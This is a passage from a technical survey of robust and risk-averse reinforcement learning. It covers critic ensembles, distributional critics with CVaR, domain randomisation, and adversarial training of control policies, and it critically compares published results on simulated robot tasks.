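Fellows and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with sparse rewards, a car that must climb a hill and a pole that must swing upright, where the agent is penalized for effort until it reaches the goal. The method solved both in all five runs. SAC learned to do nothing, and a single-critic SAC reached the goal in only one run of five. A variant that treated the ensemble as a posterior over values failed on both tasks. This is good evidence that the distinction matters for exploration, though from only two tasks.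 Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* that this method, like others that learn values without a model, does not make the agent Bayes-optimal.

### Shared targets can produce optimism

TD3, SAC, REDQ, SAC-N and AEA all give every critic in the ensemble the same target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that, with a fixed dataset, a shared pessimistic target can make the final estimate higher than it would be without pessimism.

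Their analysis uses very wide neural networks, which behave like linear models during training. Let R be the vector of recorded rewards, and let Qᵢ be critic i's estimates for the next states in the data, with the actions the policy would take there. After critic i has fitted a vector of targets y, these estimates are

Qᵢ = Cy + eᵢ.

The matrix C describes how strongly each target influences each estimate and is the same for all critics. The vector eᵢ is what remains of critic i's random starting weights and averages to zero across the ensemble. The pessimistic value is the mean of the Qᵢ minus their standard deviation.

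With independent targets, critic i uses y = R + γQᵢ. Solving for Qᵢ gives (I − γC)⁻¹(CR + eᵢ), so the pessimistic value is

(I − γC)⁻¹CR − std[(I − γC)⁻¹eᵢ].

With a shared target, all critics use y = R + γL, where L is the pessimistic value itself. The critics then differ only by eᵢ, so L = C(R + γL) − std[eᵢ], and therefore

L = (I − γC)⁻¹CR − (I − γC)⁻¹ std[eᵢ].

The first term equals the value without pessimism in both cases. With independent targets, the penalty is a standard deviation, which can't be negative. With a shared target, the penalty is a standard deviation multiplied by a matrix that can have negative entries.

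Two transitions are enough to show the effect. Suppose the estimates at the two next states have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the only influence is that raising the second target by 1 lowers the first estimate by 0.5, as can happen when a fitted line tilts. With a shared target, the penalty of 3 at the second state lowers the second target by 2.7, which raises the first estimate by 1.35. Subtracting the first state's own penalty of 1 leaves a bonus of 0.35. With independent targets and independent errors, the first state instead has a penalty of 1.68.

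Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with random data and linear critics, and found such a bonus somewhere in the data in 221 of them. To fix this, their algorithm, MSG, gives each critic its own target and applies pessimism only when it updates the policy, which maximises the critics' mean minus four or eight standard deviations. They also add a term that favours recorded actions, because they found it necessary for some datasets.

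In the tests of MSG, a simulated four-legged robot must cross mazes after training on recordings of arbitrary walks. It has to combine pieces of different walks and receives a reward only at the goal. The table gives success rates in percent. CQL and IQL are earlier offline methods.

| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
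| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The scores for CQL and IQL come from earlier papers, while MSG's are for the best of eight settings on each task, which may inflate its lead. The comparison with shared targets is cleaner because it changes only two lines of code. With shared targets, both the minimum and the mean minus the spread failed completely on these mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics. On standard running tasks, the minimum of four critics with shared targets is on par with MSG according to the main text, but much worse according to an appendix.

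Excessive pessimism from shared targets could also explain the maze results, so they don't prove that the optimism bonus was to blame. When all influences are positive, a shared target adds up the standard deviations of successive steps, whereas independent targets let independent errors partly cancel. Over a long path with the same σ at each step and γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 100σ with shared targets and 7σ with independent ones. In a large maze with a single distant reward, a penalty of 100σ could easily outweigh the reward.

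### Cheaper ensembles

Separate networks take a lot of computation. In tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, training with 64 critics ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. They also tried three designs from supervised learning that need less computation because the critics share most of their weights. One of these did well on the running tasks, but all three were unreliable in the mazes and failed for most settings.

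*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) extends a design of this kind. All critics share one weight matrix per layer, and each critic rescales the matrix's rows and columns with its own two vectors. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten critics need 70,656 weights instead of 655,360. On one running task, the method took 17.8 seconds per training epoch and used 0.97 gigabytes of memory, compared with 103 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes for PBRL, which uses separate critics.

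Over 15 datasets from three running tasks, the method averaged 83.6 points on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 74.4 for PBRL and 71.2 for EDAC with ten critics. Part of that lead may come from other features, such as a term that rewards imitating recorded actions and settings tuned separately for each dataset. The method also uses a shared minimum as its target. The tests include no mazes, so they don't show whether it avoids the failures that Ghasemipour and colleagues found there.

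### Whether the spread is large where data is missing

All of these offline methods rely on the critics disagreeing about actions that the data doesn't cover. *UNIQ* (2026) calls the spread of an ensemble a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in unseen regions, citing results from supervised learning. It also says that the scale of the spread depends on the task, so it calibrates the spread before using it as a penalty.

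A small experiment by Ghasemipour and colleagues supports the claim. The states form a line from −1 to 1, the policy always moves right by 0.1, and the reward lies at the right end. They removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33. With independent targets, the critics agreed to the right of the gap but disagreed inside it and to its left, where the policy had yet to cross the gap. The spread thus reflected missing data in the states the policy would reach later, as well as in its current state.

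However, the result depended on how the networks' weights were scaled. With one standard scaling, the spread nearly vanished as the networks grew wider, although the data had not changed, while with another it kept its shape.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) uses linear models to explain why this can happen. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in all the training data. Training finds the right w₁ but leaves w₂ at its random starting value. At the point (0, 1), the spread of the ensemble therefore equals the standard deviation of the starting weights. Changing that standard deviation from 0.1 to 10 changes the spread from 0.1 to 10, even though the training data gives no information about w₂ in either case. The spread is positive where data is missing, but its size depends on a setting of the training procedure.

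Ensembles of critics can do poorly on narrow datasets. If the data contains only good actions, the critics have no examples showing that other actions are bad. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that critics trained on expert recordings of a hopping robot were overconfident outside the data, which made their spread less useful than on other datasets. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, EDAC with ten critics scored 103.6 on medium-quality data for this robot but only 77.0 on expert data, with a standard deviation of 43.9 between runs.

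*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured this problem directly, but in an ensemble of learned dynamics models rather than critics. The models' disagreement ranked their errors fairly well on data from the policy that performs the task (correlation 0.68), but barely at all on data from random actions (0.03). If critics behave the same way, their disagreement is a poor guide to their errors on actions unlike the policy's own, where a pessimistic agent most needs it.

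### The gap to a robustness guarantee

Even a perfectly calibrated spread would measure only uncertainty about the environment that produced the critics' data, not how another environment might differ. Suppose a designer trains ten critics for the Half-Cheetah with unlimited data, always at a ground friction of 0.4. In the ideal case, all ten converge to the same correct values, so the spread is zero and the minimum equals the mean. The resulting policy has no protection at a friction of 0.1. A robust Markov decision process would still include that case, because the designer chooses its uncertainty set and more training data doesn't shrink it.

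The same applies to uncertainty sets over critic values, as in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. These sets contain candidate values for the training environment and do not bound changes to the dynamics. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an ensemble of distributional critics to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but this separation also adds no information about a different environment. When training includes an adversary, more pessimism isn't necessarily better, and *UACER* (2025) favours optimistic aggregation.

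The SAC policy that Vernade and colleagues tested had also learned from the minimum of two critics, and it ran poorly after they halved the joint damping. An actor normally runs without its critics after training, so their disagreement couldn't have revealed the change. Checking the critics wouldn't have helped at first either, because their estimates depend only on the state and the action, and a robot with worn joints starts in the same states as a new one.

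## Critics that learn the distribution of returns

A distributional critic learns the probability distribution of returns, so an actor can avoid actions that do well on average but occasionally end very badly. The spread of an ensemble instead reflects uncertainty about the expected return.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Z(s, a) be the random return after action a in state s, with mean Q(s, a). For a given policy,

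Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′),

where the next state s′ and action a′ are themselves random. The update multiplies every possible future return by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the results over the possible next states. The ordinary Bellman update averages them instead.

Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020) summarise the theory in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*. For a fixed policy, the update is a γ-contraction in the Wasserstein distance, so repeated updates converge to the true distribution of returns. If the agent also switches to the action with the highest mean, the means still converge to the optimal values, but the distributions may not converge. Suppose one action always returns 5 and another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. A tiny change in the estimates can switch the agent from one to the other, which leaves the mean at 5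 but changes the distribution.

### Categorical and quantile critics

A categorical critic fixes a list of possible returns, called atoms, and learns their probabilities. C51, an influential version from 2017, uses 51 atoms. They are equally spaced between a minimum and maximum return that the designer picks (*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, 2019).

After an update, the returns usually lie between atoms, so the critic splits each return's probability between the atoms on either side. Suppose the atoms are 0, 5 and 10, and the next state offers the earlier bet, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the update leaves 10 where it is and moves 0 to 1. The return of 1 has probability 0.1, which the critic splits into 0.08 at 0 and 0.02 at 5. The mean stays at 9.1, but the CVaR at the 5 percent level drops from 1 to 0, so a coarse grid can distort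 the part of the distribution that a risk-averse actor uses.

Training minimises the KL divergence from the resulting target to the critic's output. The method provably converges if it uses a table of values, the optimal policy is unique and some further conditions hold. Lindenberg and colleagues described its convergence with neural networks as an open question.

A quantile critic fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. With five outputs, z₁ to z₅ estimate the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the return. Each of the next state's quantiles provides a target yⱼ = r + γzⱼ(s′, a′), and each output moves by

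zᵢ ← zᵢ + step size · (τᵢ − share of targets below zᵢ),

where τᵢ is the output's percentile written as a fraction.

Suppose the targets are 1, 8.2, 10, 10 and 11.8, and all five outputs equal 5. One target in five is below 5. With a step size of 1, the output for the 10th percentile moves by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, to 4.9, and the median moves by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, to 5.3. If the targets stay the same and the steps shrink, the 10th percentile settles at 1 and the median at 10. *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta, 2022) uses a common variant that takes smaller steps when the error is small.

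### Risk-averse actors

An ordinary actor maximises the average of the critic's quantiles, and a risk-averse actor maximises a weighted average that gives the low quantiles more weight. Kanazawa and colleagues use 12 quantiles, so for CVaR at level 1/3, the lowest four get a weight of 1/4 each and the rest get zero. Other weights that add up to 1 give other distorted expectations.

In *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Théate and Ernst (2022) choose actions by a weighted sum of the mean return and a tail measure such as CVaR. For the bet, the mean is 9 and the CVaR at the 20 percent level is 5, so equal weights give 7. They aim to maximise the expected return while limiting the probability of a very low one, and concede that using the weighted sum isn't exactly equivalent to this.

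The critic's targets must use the next action a′ that the risk-averse actor chooses. Otherwise the critic learns the returns of a policy that the agent doesn't follow.

### Return distributions and distributions over critics

A return distribution and an ensemble of critics both produce a spread of numbers, but the spreads can behave in opposite ways.

With a deterministic simulator, a deterministic policy and a fixed starting state, every run is identical. If one run returns 5,000, the mean is 5,000 and so is the CVaR at every level. Maximising CVaR is then the same as maximising the mean, however wrong the simulator is. A real robot with worn joints might return only 1,000, but the simulator's return distribution doesn't include that outcome. KL balls around such a simulator fail for the same reason.

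A random starting position doesn't give the critic a spread of returns to learn, because the critic learns a separate distribution for each state. Kanazawa and colleagues tested their method on an agent that starts at a random position near one corner of a cube and searches the cube for a small target. The task has no other randomness, so they gave the critics a single quantile.

The standard deviation of the bet's return is 3, however much data the critic has. The critic's error in the mean return shrinks with data, from about 0.3 after a hundred trials to 0.003 after a million, so the members of an ensemble end up agreeing. A risk-averse actor still has a reason to avoid the bet, but it can no longer detect the risk from the ensemble's disagreement.

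In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) want to penalise the variance of the return, but one of their methods estimates it from the disagreement between several tables of values, each of which skips a random half of the transitions. All the tables learn from the same targets. With the shrinking step sizes that convergence proofs of this kind assume, the tables converge to the same values, and the penalty disappears even if returns still vary. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, so it doesn't show that the penalty measures risk. Panda and colleagues nevertheless report reductions of up to 83 percent in the steady-state variance of returns. This may be because noisy returns also make the tables disagree before they converge.

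A designer can turn uncertainty about the model into randomness in the return by drawing physical constants at random for each training episode. If the floor's friction varies between 0.3 and 0.5 and the critic can't observe it, the return distribution includes the effect of friction, and CVaR gives more weight to the friction values at which the policy does badly. The method offers no guarantee at a friction of 0.1, which never occurs in training.

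### Why the best CVaR at each step is not enough

A distributional critic makes it easy to choose the action with the best CVaR in each state. As in the earlier example with an optional fee, choosing actions this way generally doesn't maximise the CVaR of the total return, because the critic's distribution covers only future rewards, not past losses.

The standard remedy is to add information about past rewards to the state. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that Lim and Malik (2022) avoid this step only by assuming that some policy based on the original state is optimal. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives approximate guarantees for static CVaR by combining distributional updates with a grid search over the starting value of the added variable. The grid works because changing this value by 0.1 changes the objective by at most 0.1. Policy gradient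 methods can instead directly improve the CVaR of the total return by adjusting the policy's weights, as in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024).

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes another mistake, training an ordinary distributional critic and using CVaR only to choose actions after training. The critic then evaluates each action as if a risk-neutral policy would choose all later actions.

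The test used a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. In 20 percent of episodes, a guard watches the short path and deducts an average of 32 points. The expected deduction is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose to the long path's extra steps. The short path is therefore better on average, but the long path is better for CVaR at the 5 percent level.

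| Method | Mean return | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, risk-neutral | 4 | −63 |
| Quantile critic, risk-neutral | 3 | −73 |
| Quantile critic, CVaR only after training | −32 | −39 |
| Quantile critic, CVaR during and after training | −32 | −32 |
| Policy gradient on CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

Using CVaR during training as well removed the inconsistency, but the resulting agent still didn't learn to take the long path. Its scores match those of the policy gradient method, which targets the CVaR of the total return directly, so the remaining failure has a cause other than the inconsistency.

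### Learning only from the worst trajectories

Greenberg and colleagues call this cause "blindness to success". A standard CVaR policy gradient runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst 5 percent. In the maze, these were episodes in which the agent met a guard or never reached the target. Early in training, about 10 percent of episodes happened to reach the target by the long path, and this share later rose to as much as 50 percent. None of these successful episodes was among the worst 5 percent, so the agent never learned from them.

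It did learn to avoid the guard. After about ten updates, in most batches, all the episodes in the worst 5 percent had the same return, −32. The gradient weights each of these episodes by how far its return lies below the edge of the tail. That distance was now zero, so learning stopped.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that such a plateau can be almost impossible to escape. If the worst 25 percent of returns are identical, the CVaR level is 5 percent and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

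Their method, CeSoR, first learns from all sampled episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, while making guards more common and their penalties larger in the training episodes. Both parts are necessary in the maze. With gradual narrowing alone, the agent saw successful long-path episodes but preferred the short path, and by the time it became cautious enough to avoid guards, it no longer tried the long path. On a server allocation task, CeSoR's average cost in the worst 1 percent of cases was 44 percent lower than that of a risk-neutral agent and 17 percent lower than that of the standard CVaR method. CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible on a real machine.

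### Tests under changed conditions

In an early test, *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Zhang and Chen, 2020) compared actors that maximise CVaR with one that maximises the mean, all using the same kind of distributional critic. Singh and colleagues trained the actors on three simulated walking and running tasks, with five random seeds, then evaluated them with no added noise and with three levels of random noise on the actions. On all three tasks, at least one risk-averse actor did better than the risk-neutral one at every noise level.

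Only the actor's objective differed, so a better type of critic can't explain the gain. But the gain also appeared without noise, so at least part of it came from better learning rather than greater tolerance of disturbances. On HalfCheetah, the best setting ignored only the highest 10 percent of predicted returns. The standard simulator for this task is deterministic, so an accurate critic would have predicted almost no spread in returns. The setting may have helped by discarding the critic's most overestimated values, much as pessimism does in an ensemble. Noise on the actions is also a narrow test because it leaves the robot's mass, joints and terrain unchanged.

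In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground. Joint stiffness, joint damping and sensor noise were random, so returns varied between runs. Their method adds a constraint to PPO, which maximises the expected return while keeping the CVaR above a threshold that rises as the policy improves. An ordinary critic estimates the expected return, and the CVaR is computed from the returns of sampled trajectories.

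Zeng and Dixit tested the policies in eight unseen simulated settings with changes to dynamics, contacts, sensing noise and terrain. They report nearly twice the mean and tail performance of ordinary PPO trained in the same environment. In the training environment, at a CVaR level of 25 percent, the two methods ended with similar returns over ten runs. Both used the same network architecture, so the advantage in unseen settings probably comes from the constraint rather than a better-trained critic.

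Zeng and Dixit also used a quantile critic to train an actor that maximises CVaR. It learned less well than PPO, which they attribute to the little weight it gives successful trajectories. This version changes both the critic and the objective, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The strongest of these results for risk aversion therefore comes from a method without a distributional critic.

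The training details matter too. An earlier method used the same kind of constraint but didn't limit the size of its policy updates or estimate the reward beyond the end of short trajectories. It was unstable and learned more slowly. Ideally, the constraint would apply in the environment where the robot will operate, but Zeng and Dixit could only enforce it in the simulator during training.

The right level of caution depends on the terrain, because a policy suited to rocks may be too slow on flat ground. Zeng and Dixit therefore trained several policies with different CVaR levels and let the robot choose among them based on the rewards it received. It found the best one for an unknown terrain within two minutes. With this method, the robot can adapt to conditions the designer didn't anticipate, but it has to try policies that may fail.

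### Combining ensembles with distributional critics

The rule for combining the distributions predicted by an ensemble of critics determines whether disagreement between critics counts as risk. Suppose one critic predicts a return of 10 with certainty and another predicts 0 with certainty. Lindenberg and colleagues average the probabilities, which gives an even chance of 0 or 10. Kanazawa and colleagues average the quantiles, which gives a return of 5 with certainty. The CVaR at the 50 percent level is 0 under the first rule and 5 under the second, so only the first makes a risk-averse actor avoid actions on which the critics disagree.

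Truncated quantile critics (TQC), a 2020 method by Arsenii Kuznetsov and co-authors, pool the quantiles of several critics and drop the highest ones from the training target. If the top tenth is dropped, the average of the rest equals CVaR at the 90 percent level. However, the truncation is meant to correct overestimation, and the actor maximises the ordinary mean.

Valencia, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *CTD4*, let each critic predict a normal distribution and combine the predictions with a formula from the Kalman filter. For two critics with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the combined mean is

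μ₁ + k(μ₂ − μ₁), with k = σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

If the means are 10 and 4 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, k is 0.2 and the combined mean is 8.8. A Kalman filter gives more weight to more precise sensors, but σ here is the predicted spread of returns rather than the error in the predicted mean. A critic that wrongly predicts almost no spread would therefore dominate the combined mean. The actor maximises only the combined mean, so CTD4 isn't risk-averse.

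In experiments with five seeds on two simulated control tasks, combining the critics' estimates by Kalman fusion made learning faster and more stable than taking their minimum or average. Valencia and colleagues also varied the number of critics and chose three, because ten could perform worse. On ten tasks, CTD4 matched or outperformed TD3 and REDQ. But these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of learning a distribution, because they don't include the same ensemble with ordinary critics.

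Kanazawa and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown. They start from DDPG, a basic actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, and add quantile critics, an ensemble whose disagreement guides exploration, several actors, and finally CVaR. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over 20 seeds on a simulated one-legged robot.

| Version | Return |
|---|---|
| DDPG | 1,111 ± 296 |
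| One quantile critic | 1,266 ± 149 |
| Three quantile critics with guided exploration | 1,632 ± 231 |
| The same with three actors | 1,675 ± 242 |
| The same with CVaR over the lowest third | 1,742 ± 191 |

The largest gain, 366 points, comes from adding critics and guided exploration together. Both seem to matter. The single-actor version scored 1,382 with two critics instead of three, and the risk-neutral version with three actors scored 1,413 when guided exploration stopped partway through training. Adding CVaR raised the return by only 67 points, about one standard error of the difference. Kanazawa and colleagues describe this task as deterministic, so under an accurate return distribution CVaR would differ little from the mean. They tested the agents only under the original dynamics.

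Their power-grid task has more randomness, and the ranking of the agents reverses during training. After 4,800 steps, the average return over ten seeds was −122.8 for DDPG, −91.9 with one quantile critic and −48.3 with three critics and guided exploration. After 15,000 steps, DDPG was ahead at −27.1, compared with −38.9 for the single quantile critic and −45.8 for the three critics. Kanazawa and colleagues call the final performances similar, but DDPG's lead over the single quantile critic is more than three standard errors. All three agents maximised the mean, so the quantile critic sped up early learning on this task without producing a better final policy.

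## Adversarial training and tests under shared perturbations

Neither ensembles nor distributional critics protect a policy against conditions that are missing from their data, so the designer has to include those conditions in training. An exact robust method would search the whole uncertainty set for the worst case. Deep reinforcement learning replaces that search with methods that need less computation, such as a second network that attacks the policy, random changes to the simulator, or a formula for the worst nearby distribution.

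### Adversaries that push the robot

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the 2017 scheme of Pinto and co-authors, trains two policies in the same simulator. The protagonist controls the robot's joints, and the adversary applies bounded forces to parts of its body. The aim is to solve

max over π of min over ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the protagonist's policy and ν the adversary's. In practice, the two take turns to train.

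The minimum covers only disturbances that the adversary's forces can produce. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust methods, limits the adversary to 5 newtons at the Half-Cheetah's torso and feet. If the 6.36-kilogram torso were 10 percent heavier, the extra weight alone would be 6.2 newtons, which a 5-newton push on the torso can't reproduce. But the adversary can change its push at every step, so the protagonist also trains against disturbances that no fixed change to the robot would cause.

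A trained adversary may not find the worst of the forces it is allowed to apply, so the return measured against it is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. Training the policy and the adversary in alternation can also become unstable, as it does on some linear-quadratic problems.

### Random physical parameters

Domain randomisation draws physical constants ξ, such as masses and friction, at the start of each episode and maximises the average return:

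max over π of E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a distribution p.

J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return when the constants are ξ. There is no opponent, so training avoids the instability of a two-player game. Training also keeps the constants fixed during an episode, whereas a rectangular adversary can change them. In Bayesian terms, the agent maximises its expected return under a prior p over models. A policy with memory can infer the constants during the episode, while one that sees only the current state has to compromise between the possible values.

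A high average return does not guarantee a good worst case, even inside the training range. Suppose friction takes ten equally likely values. One policy returns 100 at nine of them and 0 at the tenth, and another returns 85 at all ten. Domain randomisation selects the first policy because its average return is higher, at 90.

### Distributionally robust soft actor-critic

The method of Cui and colleagues keeps the worst case but moves it into the Bellman update. With a KL ball of radius δ around the model it learns from recorded data, the worst case for the next state's value is again

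max over β > 0 of { J(β) − δ/β },

where J(β) is the exponential criterion applied to that value.

The best β differs between states and actions, and searching for it separately for each pair is slow. Cui and colleagues therefore train a network that outputs β for any state and action, and adjust it with five gradient steps per update. Training took less than 2 percent as long as with separate searches, and robustness was similar. RFQI, an earlier offline method for total variation balls, uses 1,000 such steps per update. It took 93 minutes to train on a cart-pole task, compared with 4 minutes for the new method.

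With these shortcuts, the computed value is no longer a reliable lower bound, even for models inside the KL ball. Because the formula is a maximum, a network that misses the best β produces a value below the true worst case, which makes the estimate more cautious. But the learned model supplies only a few possible next states, which will usually miss a rare disaster, so sampling tends to make the estimate too high. The critic's own errors can raise or lower it.

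The benefit varied by task. The 9.8-fold advantage over ordinary SAC comes from a lunar landing task with engine power cut by 30 percent. With a 20 percent perturbation, the robust method scored 240 on this task, while all other methods fell below 180. On HalfCheetah, it stayed above 6,300 when the damping of a back joint varied by up to 50 percent, while SAC fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6 percent. A ratio such as 9.8 is hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because it becomes very large when the weaker method scores close to zero.

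### What an entropy bonus protects against

Ordinary SAC has some robustness built in, because it adds α times the entropy of the policy to the reward. For a state with n actions, a short calculation with the KL divergence gives

E_π[r] + α · entropy(π) − α log n = min over c of E_π[r − c].

An opponent lowers the reward of each action a by c(a), which may be negative. It must keep the unweighted average of exp(c(a)/α) over the n actions at or below 1, so lowering one reward a lot requires raising others. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case reward against this opponent.

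Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and α = 1. If the agent always takes the first action, the opponent can cut its reward to 0.31. The best policy under the entropy bonus takes the first action 73 percent of the time. The opponent's best reply then gives both actions a reward of 0.62, which is the agent's guaranteed expected reward.

The same identity holds in every state of a longer task, because changing the rewards doesn't affect how the state changes. But the protection covers only changes in rewards, not changes in friction, mass or delay. It also shrinks as α does. At α = 0.005, the starting value in *UACER*'s experiments, the opponent in this example could lower a reward by at most 0.0035.

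### Steadier critics for adversarial training

In adversarial training, the adversary keeps changing, so the values that the protagonist's critic has to estimate keep changing too. Several methods restrain the adversary. CAT increases its strength on a fixed schedule, and QARL uses a temperature parameter to make it more rational over time. MixedNE-LD instead adds noise to the gradient steps to help the players escape poor solutions.

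*UACER* builds on QARL but changes the critics. Each player has five critics, which differ in their starting weights and activation functions. Both the training target and the policy's objective use

mean + w · spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the five estimates. The weight w starts at 1 and decays exponentially, to 0.19 by the end of training. This rule is optimistic, whereas SAC's minimum is pessimistic.

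*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACER, which also builds on QARL. RACER keeps two critics and their minimum, but penalises disagreement between them. It also changes the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) is positive in risky states, for example when the robot's torso drops below a threshold. This is meant to discourage the adversary from making the robot fall repeatedly, since a robot that keeps falling collects little useful data. However, the protagonist doesn't receive R(s), so the game is no longer zero-sum, and even a perfect solution need not be the policy with the best worst case.

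Both papers freeze the protagonist after training and train a new adversary against it. The table shows average returns against this new adversary over five seeds.

| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cart-pole swing-up, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 | 14 ± 16 | 107 ± 183 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 227 ± 54 | 15 ± 14 | 0 ± 0 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 193 ± 14 | 10 ± 10 | 0 ± 0 |
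| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 | 9 ± 8 | 111 ± 189 |
| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 | 97 ± 17 | 335 ± 7 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 | – | – |

UACER's lead is clear on Hopper-Hop. On Cheetah-Run, UACER and RACER both lead QARL by less than one standard error. The two papers print identical baseline results for the shared tasks, but one labels the ± values standard errors and the other standard deviations. This affects the evidence on Walker-Run, where UACER's lead over RARL is 1.7 standard errors under the first label and 3.7 under the second. The same five researchers wrote both papers, yet the later one doesn't compare RACER with UACER, which scored higher on both shared tasks.

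RACER's other two tasks add little evidence. On Hopper-Stand, RACER scored 190 ± 191, compared with 153 ± 112 for RARL. On a cart-pole balancing task, four methods, including ordinary SAC, scored about 498, so the task doesn't distinguish them.

The ablations of UACER suggest that its optimism matters most. Replacing the weighted sum with the minimum hurt performance more than going back to two critics or making the critics less diverse. Three pessimistic rules for combining the five critics all did worse than the optimistic one. Adding more than five critics did not help further. The ensemble seems to help by encouraging exploration early in training, rather than by making the protagonist cautious. Training also became steadier on three of the four tasks. On the sparse cart-pole task, UACER's average drop between successive evaluations was 17 percent, compared with 36 percent for QARL. On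 Cheetah-Run it was 7.7 percent, worse than the 4.5 percent of ordinary SAC.

UACER's theorem bounds the error of its combined critic estimate but does not establish robustness. If every critic is unbiased and has a standard deviation of at most σ, the final error is at most a small multiple of σ. The proof treats the average of the critics as exact. However, the average of five unbiased critics with independent errors would still have a standard deviation of up to about 0.45σ, and critics trained against a changing adversary are unlikely to be unbiased.

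For RACER, the evidence is better for the gentler adversary than for the penalty on disagreement. On Walker-Run, easing the attacks in risky states led to higher returns than ignoring the risk, and strengthening the attacks there made training much worse. The penalty on disagreement is

λ(q₁ − q₂)²/(4S),

where q₁ and q₂ are the two critics' estimates and S is their average size. Wu and colleagues recommend λ = 0.0001. If the estimates are around 50 and differ by 10, the penalty then pulls on each critic only as strongly as an error of 0.000005 in its ordinary target would. Such a small pull could hardly affect training. In their test of different values on Walker-Run, the score went from 214 without the penalty to 239, 264, 205 and 216 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 0.01 in tenfold steps. With standard deviations of around 50 and five seeds, this irregular pattern could well be due to chance.

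### Attacks on observations

An adversary can also falsify the policy's observations without acting on the robot. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares standard training with training against the strongest adversary of this kind.

In their theoretical model, the two goals don't conflict, because the same policy is optimal with and without attacks. The adversary may only replace the true state with one that has the same optimal action. For example, if braking is the best action at every speed between 0.9 and 1.1, an optimal policy brakes at any reading in that range.

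Policy gradient methods don't necessarily find that policy. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which need not be the global optimum. The proof assumes a nearly optimal adversary at every step, along with smoothness and convexity conditions. They argue that the strongest adversary creates many additional points of this kind, where policies are robust but earn little. Their experiments with neural policies fit this account:

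| Task | Training | No attack | MAD attack | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Standard | 3,081 | 1,763 | 79 |
| | Adversarial | 2,101 | 2,225 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | Standard | 4,662 | 4,507 | 336 |
| | Adversarial | 2,095 | 1,944 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 5,048 | 918 | −213 |
| | Adversarial | 1,412 | 1,402 | 1,079 |
| Ant | Standard | 5,381 | 1,768 | −3,107 |
| | Adversarial | 1,709 | 1,839 | 1,648 |

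Adversarial training raised the worst score on every task, but it lowered the return without attacks by 32 to 72 percent. Relative losses alone would therefore overstate its benefit. The adversarially trained Ant lost only about 3 percent of its return under the worst attack, partly because its return without attacks was already much lower. To reduce this trade-off, Li and colleagues adjust the adversary's strength during training. They report that this consistently outperforms training against the full-strength adversary.

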